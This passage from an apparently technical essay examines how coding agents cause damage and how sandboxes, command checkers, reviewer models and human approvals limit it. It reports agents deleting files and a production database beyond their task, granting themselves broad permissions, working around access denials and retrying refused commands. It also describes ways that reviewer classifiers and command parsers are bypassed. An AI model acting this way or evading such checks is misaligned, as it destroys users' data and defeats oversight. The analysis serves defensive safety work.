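His explanation covers the most common pattern, but two other reports from that July are closer to the study's "wrong scope" than to a confused variable. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the model gave the developer Joey Kudish the result he had asked for, then began a cleanup he had not requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent, and Kudish had to restore files from backups. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, reports that another developer, Bruno Lemos, lost a production database when the model ran destructive tests on its own.

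In the `$HOME` deletions, the user had turned off the existing protections. People sometimes do this for ordinary reasons. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user explained that they gave the agent full access because it couldn't create files in the sandbox without running Python scripts. About 240 GB of files then disappeared from the user's D: drive, raising its free space from about 180 GB to 420 GB. Zhong and colleagues count 41 reports in which a sandbox didn't suit the work, for example because it blocked tests or builds, or didn't protect the files that needed it.

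Codex's default sandbox is the control that would have limited the damage. The model could still have created and deleted its temporary folder, because OpenAI counts temporary directories as part of the workspace. But an attempt to delete the real home directory would have failed almost everywhere outside the project. Even if the command had reached the project's files, the read-only `.git` folder would have preserved committed work.

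Vaughan writes that none of the deletions reported that week happened while Codex's sandbox or approval requests were in effect. That fits the design, but a few social media posts can't show that the sandbox always works. The better reason to rely on it is that the operating system enforces the limit regardless of what `$HOME` contains. But a user who starts Codex in the home directory itself gets much less protection, because the whole directory is then the workspace.

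The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports OpenAI's view that the deletions were extremely rare but should not happen even in full access mode. OpenAI gave no rate. Its system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's pre-release tests, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions slightly more often than GPT-5.5 in simulated use. OpenAI defines these to include actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Public reports lack this kind of evidence, but the comparison covers a broad class of behaviour and doesn't give the chance of losing a home directory.

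According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, OpenAI later told Codex not to reuse system variables for temporary folders, strengthened its automatic checks on risky deletions, and trained the models further to avoid destructive behaviour. These steps should make the accident rarer, including for people who still choose full access, but a delete command they fail to stop still runs with the user's full permissions.

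### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 25 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the previous afternoon Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups "in a single API call". The call, a request from one program to another, went to Railway, which hosted the database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

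Crane reports that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found that some credentials did not match and decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It needed a token to do this, a string that authorises requests as a password does. It searched the files it could read and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

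PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes, including production volumes. The agent sent a request to delete a volume, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The backups were in the same volume, so they were deleted along with the database. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the disruption lasted about 30 hours. Crane and Railway later said that the data had been restored.

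When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, according to Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*. Much of the coverage treated this as a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* sensibly advised caution about the details, since some came from the chatbot. When asked why it did something, a model produces a plausible explanation that may not describe what led to the action. In the December case, Claude's explanation cited a command in a log, so anyone with the log could check it. The stronger evidence about PocketOS can also be checked outside the conversation, such as the request Railway received and the token's permissions.

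Path rules and limits on writing files might have saved a home directory, but they were irrelevant here because the agent destroyed nothing on the developer's disk. A restriction on network hosts could have blocked the request only if it excluded Railway, which a team with a system hosted there would probably have allowed. An approval request could have paused the agent, but the person reading it would still have had to notice that the volume belonged to production, when the agent was supposed to be working in staging.

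A token limited to managing domains would have prevented the deletion, because Railway's servers would have refused the request regardless of what the model guessed or whether the request came from Cursor, a script or an employee. If a hosting company does not offer tokens that narrow, developers can instead keep the broad token out of every file the agent can read. Tom's Guide also recommends backups that are not connected to the development environment. These would have made recovery easier, but the production system would still have gone down.

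A guarantee based on a narrow token depends on Railway's permission checks working correctly. To find out what an agent could delete in the cloud, a developer has to list the credentials the agent can reach and check which actions the provider allows with each one.

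## Checking a command before it runs

A command checker reads the text of a command before the runtime passes it to a shell, and decides whether to run the command, refuse it or ask the user. It is easy to add because it needs nothing from the operating system and runs quickly. It can also support a safety guarantee, but only for a much smaller set of commands than most checkers try to cover.

### Lists and parsers

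Most checkers sort commands into three groups. Commands on a deny list must not run, and those on an allow list may run without approval. Everything else goes to the user or to a reviewing model. Vendors differ on what a rule matches and which rule takes precedence, as Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Rules*, Google's *Policy engine* and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* show.

| Product | A rule matches | When rules conflict | More complicated shell text |
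|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Command text, with wildcards | Deny beats ask, and ask beats allow | Splits compound commands; in Manual mode, asks if it cannot parse them |
| Codex | The first words of a command | The strictest decision wins | Treats the whole script as one command |
| Gemini CLI | A prefix or a text pattern | The highest priority number wins | Asks before redirecting input or output, unless a rule permits it |
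| VS Code Copilot | A command name or a text pattern | Requiring approval beats granting it | Checks each command its parser finds |

In Claude Code, a rule that blocks every `aws` command also blocks `aws s3 ls`, even if another rule allows that command by name. In Gemini CLI, a user can make such an exception by giving it a higher priority, but a badly chosen priority can also override a block by accident. Copilot's rules can require approval but cannot block a command. Copilot can also approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks the rules, so a user who wrote a rule to require approval may never be asked.

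One line of shell can hold several commands. For example, `npm test && git push` runs the tests and, if they pass, sends the code to a server. A rule that allows `npm test` should not also approve the push, so the checker needs a parser to split the line into separate commands. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot approve such a line only if every command in it qualifies. When it checks a command, Claude Code also ignores a few wrappers, such as `timeout`, which runs another command with a time limit.

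A parser helps only if it splits a command line the way the shell will, and shells have large, irregular grammars. Microsoft warns that its parsers may miss some commands, and it calls automatic approval in the terminal "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counts 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass command approval. Of these, 58 concerned ten mainstream coding agents, and the other 113 concerned OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

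The lists also have gaps, and a gap in a deny list is worse than one in an allow list. Omitting a harmless command from an allow list only makes the user answer an unnecessary question, whereas only the user or the reviewing model can still stop a harmful command that a deny list omits. A broad allow rule might let that command run without any question.

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured how common such gaps are. They collected 1,709 deny lists, containing 13,332 rules, from projects on GitHub. A language model proposed which file operations each list was meant to block and which other commands would have the same result. Chen and Lin then ran those commands in a sandbox and compared the resulting files. They found that between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists did not fully block the operations they were meant to block, and that completing a list would take an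 average of 217 more commands.

Some list authors had overlooked less familiar commands. Others had left out commands that also have harmless uses, and blocking those would interfere with ordinary work. Chen and Lin had to infer each list's purpose from its rules, so some authors may have wanted only to catch the usual form of a command, which deny rules do reasonably well.

### Why the text does not settle the effect

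Even with complete lists and a perfect parser, a checker that reads only the command cannot detect changes to the code that the command runs. If the agent edits the script behind `npm test`, the command stays the same, so the checker makes the same decision as before. Other build tools and test runners, such as `make` and `pytest`, also take most of their instructions from the project.

A command's effect also depends on the current folder, configuration files and environment variables, as in the `$HOME` deletions. Zhong and colleagues attribute 52 of their 290 reports to filters that checked a command's text but missed its effect.

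A checker that sees only `bash payload.sh` has the script's file name but not its contents. In *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, Jing (2026) calls any refusal based on the name alone a "fake interception". An obvious remedy is for the checker to read the script, and Jing built an experimental checker that does so. In a test with 65 scripts, 25 had forbidden effects when nothing checked them. With the checker on, none did, and all eight harmless scripts still ran.

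Reading the script works as long as the checker understands the commands in it. But a project's tests are programs in a general-purpose language, and no checker can work out the effects of every such program. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem applies to properties of a program's behavior, not its text. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

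No checker can always tell whether a program will delete a certain file. Suppose we add a line that deletes the file to the end of any program that only does a calculation. The new program deletes the file exactly when the calculation finishes. A checker that could always predict the deletion could therefore tell whether any calculation will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

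The theorem applies only to a checker that answers for every program and is never wrong. A checker that may decline to answer can allow only the commands it can show are harmless and ask the user about the rest. It never allows a harmful command by mistake, but it asks about many harmless ones.

The theorem also doesn't prevent exact answers about a restricted language. For example, we can know that `head -n 20 README.md` prints the first 20 lines of a file without being able to analyze every possible program. And because the theorem limits only prediction, an operating system can still block an unpredicted write when a program attempts it.

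### Accepting a small language

A checker that takes this approach needs a language small enough to parse exactly and large enough to be useful. Joshi points out that the checker can safely approve a command only if it reads every character as the shell will. To refuse dangerous commands reliably, however, it has to react to anything suspicious, even in text it only partly understands. A single parser can't do both well, so Joshi describes a safer arrangement that uses a strict parser for approvals and a permissive one for refusals.

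Claude Code does something similar with variable assignments, which can come before a command on the same line. A deny rule matches the command whatever variable the line sets, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is one of a few that Anthropic considers safe.

To decide which commands are simple enough to approve, a checker can either list unsafe syntax and accept everything else, or list acceptable syntax and ask about everything else. If the list omits a shell feature, the first approach approves commands that use it, while the second asks about them. The second approach is clearly safer but still hard to get right. Joshi's own runtime did not meet the rule that it should approve only commands it had read exactly.

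Codex uses a small language of this kind. It splits a script only if the script consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the script contains a variable, a wildcard, a redirection or a loop, Codex applies its rules to the whole script as a single call to the shell, which a rule that allows `git add` does not match. The splitting is therefore cautious, but a rule about a command's first words still doesn't limit the words that follow.

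In Codex, OpenAI defines `allow` as permission to run a command outside the sandbox as well as without a prompt. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company uses such rules for its own engineers' common harmless commands. This keeps routine work moving, but a rule that is too broad removes both the prompt and the sandbox from commands that need them. A team's claims about Codex's sandbox should therefore exclude every command that matches an `allow` rule.

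Jing's checker converts a command into an operation and a list of targets, and judges those instead of the command's text. It follows any links to find where each target really is, then bases its decision on that location, such as the working area or a protected folder. If it can't list in advance what a construct will do, it marks the construct as undecidable.

Such a design can easily fail open. When an earlier version could not parse a command, it produced an empty list of targets, found no target to block and let the command through. Jing changed it to refuse commands it cannot parse.

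The checker still can't carry information from one statement to the next or detect effects outside the filesystem. But unlike operating system limits, it can allow an edit and refuse a deletion in the same folder. Jing wrote the same policy for AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may access, and 8 of the 25 forbidden effects still occurred. Under such limits, permission to write to a folder includes permission to ruin what is in it.

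### ShellPlan

Li tested the checkers of eight production coding agents. In one set of 55 cases, each checker allowed effects its policy forbade in 9 to 47 of them. All eight agents share a design that makes such failures likely. The checker parses the command and decides whether to allow it, and then the runtime passes the original string to a shell, which parses it again. If the shell interprets the string differently, it can do something the checker didn't approve.

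Li's alternative, ShellPlan, reads the command once and runs the result of that reading without a shell. Take a harmless pipeline that finds the lines containing "TODO" in a project's Python files, sorts them and prints the first 20:

```
grep -n TODO src/*.py | sort | head -n 20
```

ShellPlan first compiles this text into a plan, a data structure with three commands joined by pipes. Each program's name must appear literally in the text, so a command whose name comes from a variable does not compile. ShellPlan escalates anything outside its subset of bash, meaning it runs nothing and passes the question to the developer.

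It then checks the plan against a policy. In Li's read-only policy, `grep`, `sort` and `head` are all on the allow list, but each call must also match the program's positive specification, which lists the options the program may receive, which of them take a value, and how many other arguments may follow. Each program needs its own specification because the same option can work differently in different programs. In `grep`, `-n` turns on line numbers and takes no value, so `TODO` is the text to search for. In `head`, `-n` takes the next word as its value, so `20` is a number of lines, not a file name.

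ShellPlan escalates any option or argument that the specification does not include. Its results rely heavily on these specifications. An earlier prototype without them also read commands only once, but still allowed 32 of the same 55 cases.

ShellPlan replaces the wildcard `src/*.py` with the names of the matching files in the folder. If the folder contains `app.py`, `cli.py` and `db.py`, the single word in the plan becomes three file names. ShellPlan then checks the complete list of arguments again, because these names were not in it at the first check. It also confirms that the `grep`, `sort` and `head` programs it is about to start are outside the workspace, where files in the project can't replace them.

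Finally, it starts the three programs through `execve`, the operating system call that runs a program with a given list of arguments, and connects each program's output to the next one's input. Each program receives its arguments as separate words, and no shell reads the original line.

Small changes to the pipeline can change the decision. If the agent adds `> todo.txt` to save the result, the read-only policy escalates because it lets commands redirect output only to `/dev/null`, which discards it. A policy that allows writing in the workspace can accept the file. ShellPlan checks the file's location during approval and again when it opens the file, in case another process has moved the folder in between. If the agent puts `cd src &&` at the front, ShellPlan escalates under either policy because it does not track changes to the current folder.

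Git commands need an extra check because a repository's configuration can make Git start other programs. Before running one, ShellPlan reads the configuration and continues only if every setting is on a list of harmless ones.

### What Li proves

Li proves two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. Under the first, single interpretation, if ShellPlan escalates a command, it runs no part of that command and opens none of the files the command would redirect to. If it accepts a command, every process it starts is either a command from the plan that has passed all the checks or one of a few fixed, read-only test commands of its own. No part of the command's text reaches a shell in either case.

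The proof works upwards from the smallest plans. ShellPlan starts a plan's programs at only one point in its code, after the checks. A plan can contain a smaller plan whose output becomes part of a command, but the same reasoning applies to the smaller plan, and the nesting is finite.

Single interpretation does not limit what a program does after it starts. That is the subject of the second theorem, effect containment, which applies when every program in the plan has a specification. In the form used for guarantees earlier, A is the set of accepted plans that use only specified programs, and E is any process or file write outside a short list. The list contains:

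- the plan's own commands and ShellPlan's test commands;
- helper programs that trusted configuration calls for, and anything they write;
- redirections that the policy permits;
- temporary files that `sort` creates, and updates to git's index, a file in which git keeps track of the project's files.

The assumptions, B, concern the machine and the specified programs. On the machine, the programs and configuration outside the workspace and the environment variables that ShellPlan inherits must be trustworthy, so an attacker can control only the text the agent reads and the files in the workspace. When a specified program such as `grep` or `sort` receives approved arguments, it must interpret them as its specification describes, write no other files and start no other programs.

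For the TODO pipeline, this means that three programs run and the only file any of them can write is a temporary one from `sort`. That is a guarantee in the full sense, and it holds regardless of why the model produced the command. But it does not protect secrets. Li excludes reading from the theorem, so an accepted `cat` command could still print a login key from outside the workspace. The theorem also does not cover commands that tie up the machine.

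The shell is no longer part of the trusted base, but ShellPlan's own code is, along with twenty specifications and the programs they describe. Li tested the assumption about those programs on 1,213 options and found that ShellPlan and the program always agreed on whether the option takes the next word as its value. An earlier round had found nine disagreements. The latest result is good evidence for the versions Li tested, but a new release of any of those programs could handle its options differently.

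The theorems are also about a model, so they apply to the code only if the code matches it. Reviews of two earlier versions found 14 security faults. In the version Li evaluated, 21 further attempts to cause a forbidden effect under the read-only policy all failed. When the policy allowed writing, one gap remained in how ShellPlan recognises git's internal files.

ShellPlan's results matched bash's in all 343 comparisons from recorded agent sessions, but Li did not prove that it behaves like bash. In a larger collection of shell commands, ShellPlan accepted 434 and gave a wrong result for one, because it handled the input to a nested command differently from bash. The error did not damage any files, but an agent could draw a wrong conclusion from the output.

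The attack test results are consistent with the theorems. Across six collections of test commands, ShellPlan accepted none of the 4,174 that had forbidden effects. Li also gave ten language models nine attack tasks each. The attack succeeded in 62 of 90 runs with no checker, in 6 with a language model as the judge, and in none with ShellPlan. ShellPlan typically took 1.28 milliseconds per task, compared with about six seconds for the judge. With no successes in 90 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the attack success rate still extends to 4.1 percent, so the theorems are the stronger reason to rely on ShellPlan, provided their assumptions hold.

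### The price

ShellPlan allowed none of 316 commands that were not read-only, but it escalated 12 of 161 harmless read-only commands, or 7.5 percent. The product checkers that ran under the same policy and escalated fewer than 4 percent of the harmless commands allowed between 12 and 53 of the 316.

Checking commands disrupts harmless work more when measured over a whole task. Li's ten models completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan, compared with 93 without a checker. Nobody was there to approve escalated commands, so each one failed and the model had to find another way.

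| Models | Tasks | Completed without a checker | Completed with ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | 60 | 60 | 56 |
| Four smaller models | 40 | 33 | 18 |
| All ten | 100 | 93 | 74 |

Forty of the 100 tasks deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan does not support, so the overall loss is larger than it would be in ordinary work. On the other 60, the models completed 49 with ShellPlan and 53 without it. The frontier models completed all 36 of theirs with or without it. They could usually rewrite a rejected command, while the smaller models often got stuck. A team that uses a small model to save money would therefore see a larger drop in completed tasks with this kind of checker.

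In recorded sessions, the share of read-only steps that ShellPlan accepted depended heavily on how the agent wrote its commands. ShellPlan accepted 75 percent of these steps in 48 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in public projects. In 12 sessions from OpenHands, another coding agent, it accepted none, because every command began with `cd`. Across the two sets, 90 percent of the read-only escalations were caused by `cd` and `nl`, a command that numbers the lines of a file. Li proposes tracking the current folder and writing a specification for `nl`, and both seem feasible without weakening the theorems.

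Poor input can also make a strict checker look worse than it is. When Jing blocked every script that led to a question, the checker blocked all eight harmless ones. The questions came from comments and standard lines that the test generator had added around the real commands. With those lines removed, the checker blocked none of the eight.

ShellPlan has a more serious limitation with commands that write files. Even under a policy that allowed changes to the workspace, it permitted only 2 of 20 test commands that wrote to ordinary project files. An agent can make most of its edits with a built-in tool, but a command that formats or generates code usually has to write files itself.

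The largest gap is in the tools that programmers use most. `npm`, `pytest` and `make` run code from the project, so no list of acceptable options can describe their effects, and Li leaves them outside effect containment. A developer can still put them on ShellPlan's allow list. Single interpretation then guarantees that `pytest` starts with the exact arguments that ShellPlan checked, but the tests can do anything the user's account permits. Li allowed `pytest` under an otherwise read-only policy in ordinary bug-fixing sessions with no attacker. Of the 398 accepted steps, 44 had effects that the policy forbade, and all 44 were test runs.

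Most teams will allow these commands anyway, so any guarantee about what the tests do to files has to come from limits enforced while they run.

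## Relying on the model, a reviewer model or a person

When a command checker in a current coding agent cannot tell what a command will do, either a person or a second language model that reviews the agent's actions decides whether to run it. The person does this by answering an approval request. The agent's own model has also made a judgement by choosing the command. All three can make harm much less likely, but none can guarantee safety, because each will sometimes accept a harmful action.

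### What rules cannot decide

The same command can be right for one request and wrong for another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches and issued a command to delete a batch of them, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. A rule about paths would not help in either case, because whether the command is wrong depends on what the user asked for.

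A reviewer that is given the request can check for that mismatch. In a case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The reviewer model blocked the action. Most of the wrong actions that Zhong and colleagues collected were mismatches of this kind. A sandbox permits such actions inside the workspace.

### How careful the models are

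OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can do office work without unintended damage. The tasks use realistic applications for email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous, included similar resources that a model could confuse, and complicated the permissions, but left a safe way to complete every task. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction telling the model when to stop and get the user's approval.

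| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive action, no policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Any unintended outcome, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Destructive action, with policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any unintended outcome, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate, so instructions can help. But GPT-6 Astra could still destroy something despite its zeros, and results from office tasks are weak evidence of how a model will use shell commands.

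OpenAI has better evidence about coding. It took 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending, with another model simulating the tool results. A monitoring model flagged seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's endings (0.063 percent) and 73 of Sol's (0.135 percent). In one of Astra's 34, the user had asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, and Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for its individual actions.

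GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 percent of these runs, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suspicion could have made Astra more careful than in real use. When OpenAI left out the runs with such signs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol.

The closest figures for Claude come from the predecessors of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, it found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, and those actions were aimed at finishing the user's task. This rate isn't comparable with OpenAI's rate per task, because a completion is usually a single reply and a coding session contains many.

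A model may take a destructive action even when it has the information to recognise the problem. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model registered these actions as transgressive while taking them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, describes a case in which a user asked that model to stop one evaluation and it stopped every user's evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful.

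OpenAI also tested what its models do when they hit a barrier such as an access-denied error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19 percent, mostly in low-stakes situations. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that agents had worked around restrictions, so an instruction alone does not enforce a limit.

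### How a reviewer model works

In auto mode, Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, actions that match the user's narrow allow rules, and edits inside the project without review. A reviewer model, called the classifier, checks all other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to tool servers and file operations outside the project. Auto mode ignores any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one for all Python commands, because such a rule would let the riskiest commands skip review.

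The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage processes the same information with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision. Most actions clear the first stage, which reduces the computation needed.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the tool results. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and it keeps out most injected text, which usually arrives in tool results. But if a command names a job the user never mentioned, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up. A separate check scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning for the agent when it finds any.

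When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, as in a scripted run, it stops.

Anthropic lets edits inside the project skip this review, arguing that users can check them through version control. That works for committed files, but a bad edit to uncommitted work may leave no earlier version to restore. Anthropic has since given the classifier the project's git status before commands that could discard uncommitted work, but this doesn't help with edits that skip the classifier.

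According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer replaces the person who would have answered the agent's requests to go beyond the sandbox's file and network limits. The limits themselves stay the same. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

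The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. It can approve even a high-risk action if there is what OpenAI calls a "sufficient level of user authorization". A command that it wrongly approves runs outside the sandbox, but commands that are never sent to it stay inside. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so a shell command runs with the user's full permissions if the classifier wrongly approves it or an allow rule lets it through without review.

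### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer can miss a harmful action or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. Anthropic published the Claude Code figures below in March 2026, and Trębacz and colleagues published those for Codex in April.

| Reviewer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
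| Claude Code | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond the request | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections aimed at running code or stealing data | Missed 0.7% |
| Codex | Real requests to leave the sandbox | Refused 0.9% |

When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering in the injection test, the miss rate rose to 9.8 percent. They explain that the reviewer allowed these actions mainly because they were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. The 0.9 percent false-alarm rate is approximate because some of the refusals it counts may have been correct.

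The 17 percent miss rate is probably the most useful of these numbers because it comes from actions an agent really attempted. It is based on only 52 cases, though, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The first stage alone would miss only 6.6 percent, but it would block 85 of every 1,000 harmless actions, compared with 4 for the two stages together. Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid frequent interruptions.

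In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite the history on a server. The classifier sometimes treated such a remark, or earlier approval of a similar action, as permission. These errors matter because the ability to judge intent is the best reason to have a reviewer model.

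Auto mode performed much worse in a test that concentrated on unclear permission. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment that placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority (115 of 142) and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, but it still missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorised actions it checked. Such cases are rarer in ordinary work, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of 17 percent, but it does mean that users should not rely on auto mode to resolve a vague request.

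Reviewer models can improve. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs attacked coding agents with and without a reviewer. Of 720 prompt injection attempts, none succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without a reviewer, only 0.09 percent succeeded on average, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate was 19.03 percent with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review. A reviewer therefore adds more protection when the agent's model is easier to deceive, as Li's tests with a model acting as judge also suggest.

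OpenAI has also found ways to mislead its own reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", and they don't expect systems of this type to provide one.

### What people approve

The user has an advantage over any reviewer model because they know what they meant. Anthropic accepts that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards. But few people seem to check that carefully. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of approval requests, and by August it was reporting 97 percent.

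A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They are probably more willing to refuse when asked about the work than about the wording of a command.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. One approval request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the time when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

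These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer normally would, and Anthropic published the study to support its new default. Still, people who caught three times as many of the commands would have missed more than half of them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users may choose different modes for different work.

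Part of the problem is that approval requests can be hard to evaluate. Zhong and colleagues describe a user asking Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project. The approval request displays a shell script that begins with error handling and a check that the file exists, so the user has to read code to confirm a one-word change. The text for a build command is short, but it doesn't show which files the build will read or change.

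Claude Code removes the description that accompanies a command before the classifier reviews the command, but a person still sees the description and may rely on it. Joshi recommends that an approval request begin with the runtime's own reason for asking. If the runtime can determine a reason such as "this command writes outside the project", stating it would direct the user's attention to the risk.

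People who tire of approval requests often find a way to stop them. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command that begins with `python`. A manual approval policy that looks strict may therefore involve very little review.

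### Small risks over many commands

Suppose that each command has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance that a command does no harm is 0.999, and the chance that 1,000 commands all do no harm is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.368. The chance of at least one harmful command is therefore

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.632,

or about 63 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other rates and numbers of commands.

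| Chance of harm per command | 100 commands | 1,000 commands | 10,000 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A rate of 0.1 percent is plausible. It lies between the rates of serious flags that OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, although those rates were per task and a flag doesn't always mean damage. If a reviewer model missed 17 percent of the harmful commands, the rate per command would fall to 0.017 percent, and the chance of harm over 1,000 commands would fall from 63 to about 16 percent. That is a large improvement, but a team that runs agents every day would still expect an accident eventually.

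Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only a guide. For example, the explanation of the GPT-5.6 deletions that Willison reproduced points to one recurring mistake with `$HOME`. Such a fault puts some sessions at high risk and leaves others almost unaffected. If one session in ten has a 1 percent risk per command and the rest have none, the average risk is still 0.1 percent, but only about 10 percent of 1,000-command sessions suffer any harm, and those sessions average ten harmful commands each. Everyone who uses the same model in the same situation also faces the same fault.

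One error can also lead to others within a session. An agent that mistakes a production database for a test copy may act on that belief in every later command, and refusing one command may not correct it. In an OpenAI test that began just after Auto-review had refused an action, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get past the refusal, but GPT-5.6 Sol did in 5 percent of runs, usually by sending a similar command again.

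Different reviewers also don't fail independently. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. If the two had erred independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The dangerous commands that the classifier allowed apparently tended to look harmless to people too, so multiplying the two miss rates would overstate the benefit of using both.

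The chance that at least one command is harmful is at most the sum of the chances for each command, even when errors are related. If the average chance is 0.001 percent, the risk over 1,000 commands is at most 1 percent. But the average must apply to the work in question, and an attacker can create conditions that raise it or keep trying. In tests of GPT-6 Astra by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 injection attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent.

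The sum also gets smaller if fewer actions depend on judgement. In the sample of 10,000 Codex actions, only 720 needed a decision about leaving the sandbox, although these were probably riskier than average. For the other 9,280, nobody had to predict whether a command would write outside the permitted folders, because the operating system would have blocked the write.

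## Confining commands with the operating system

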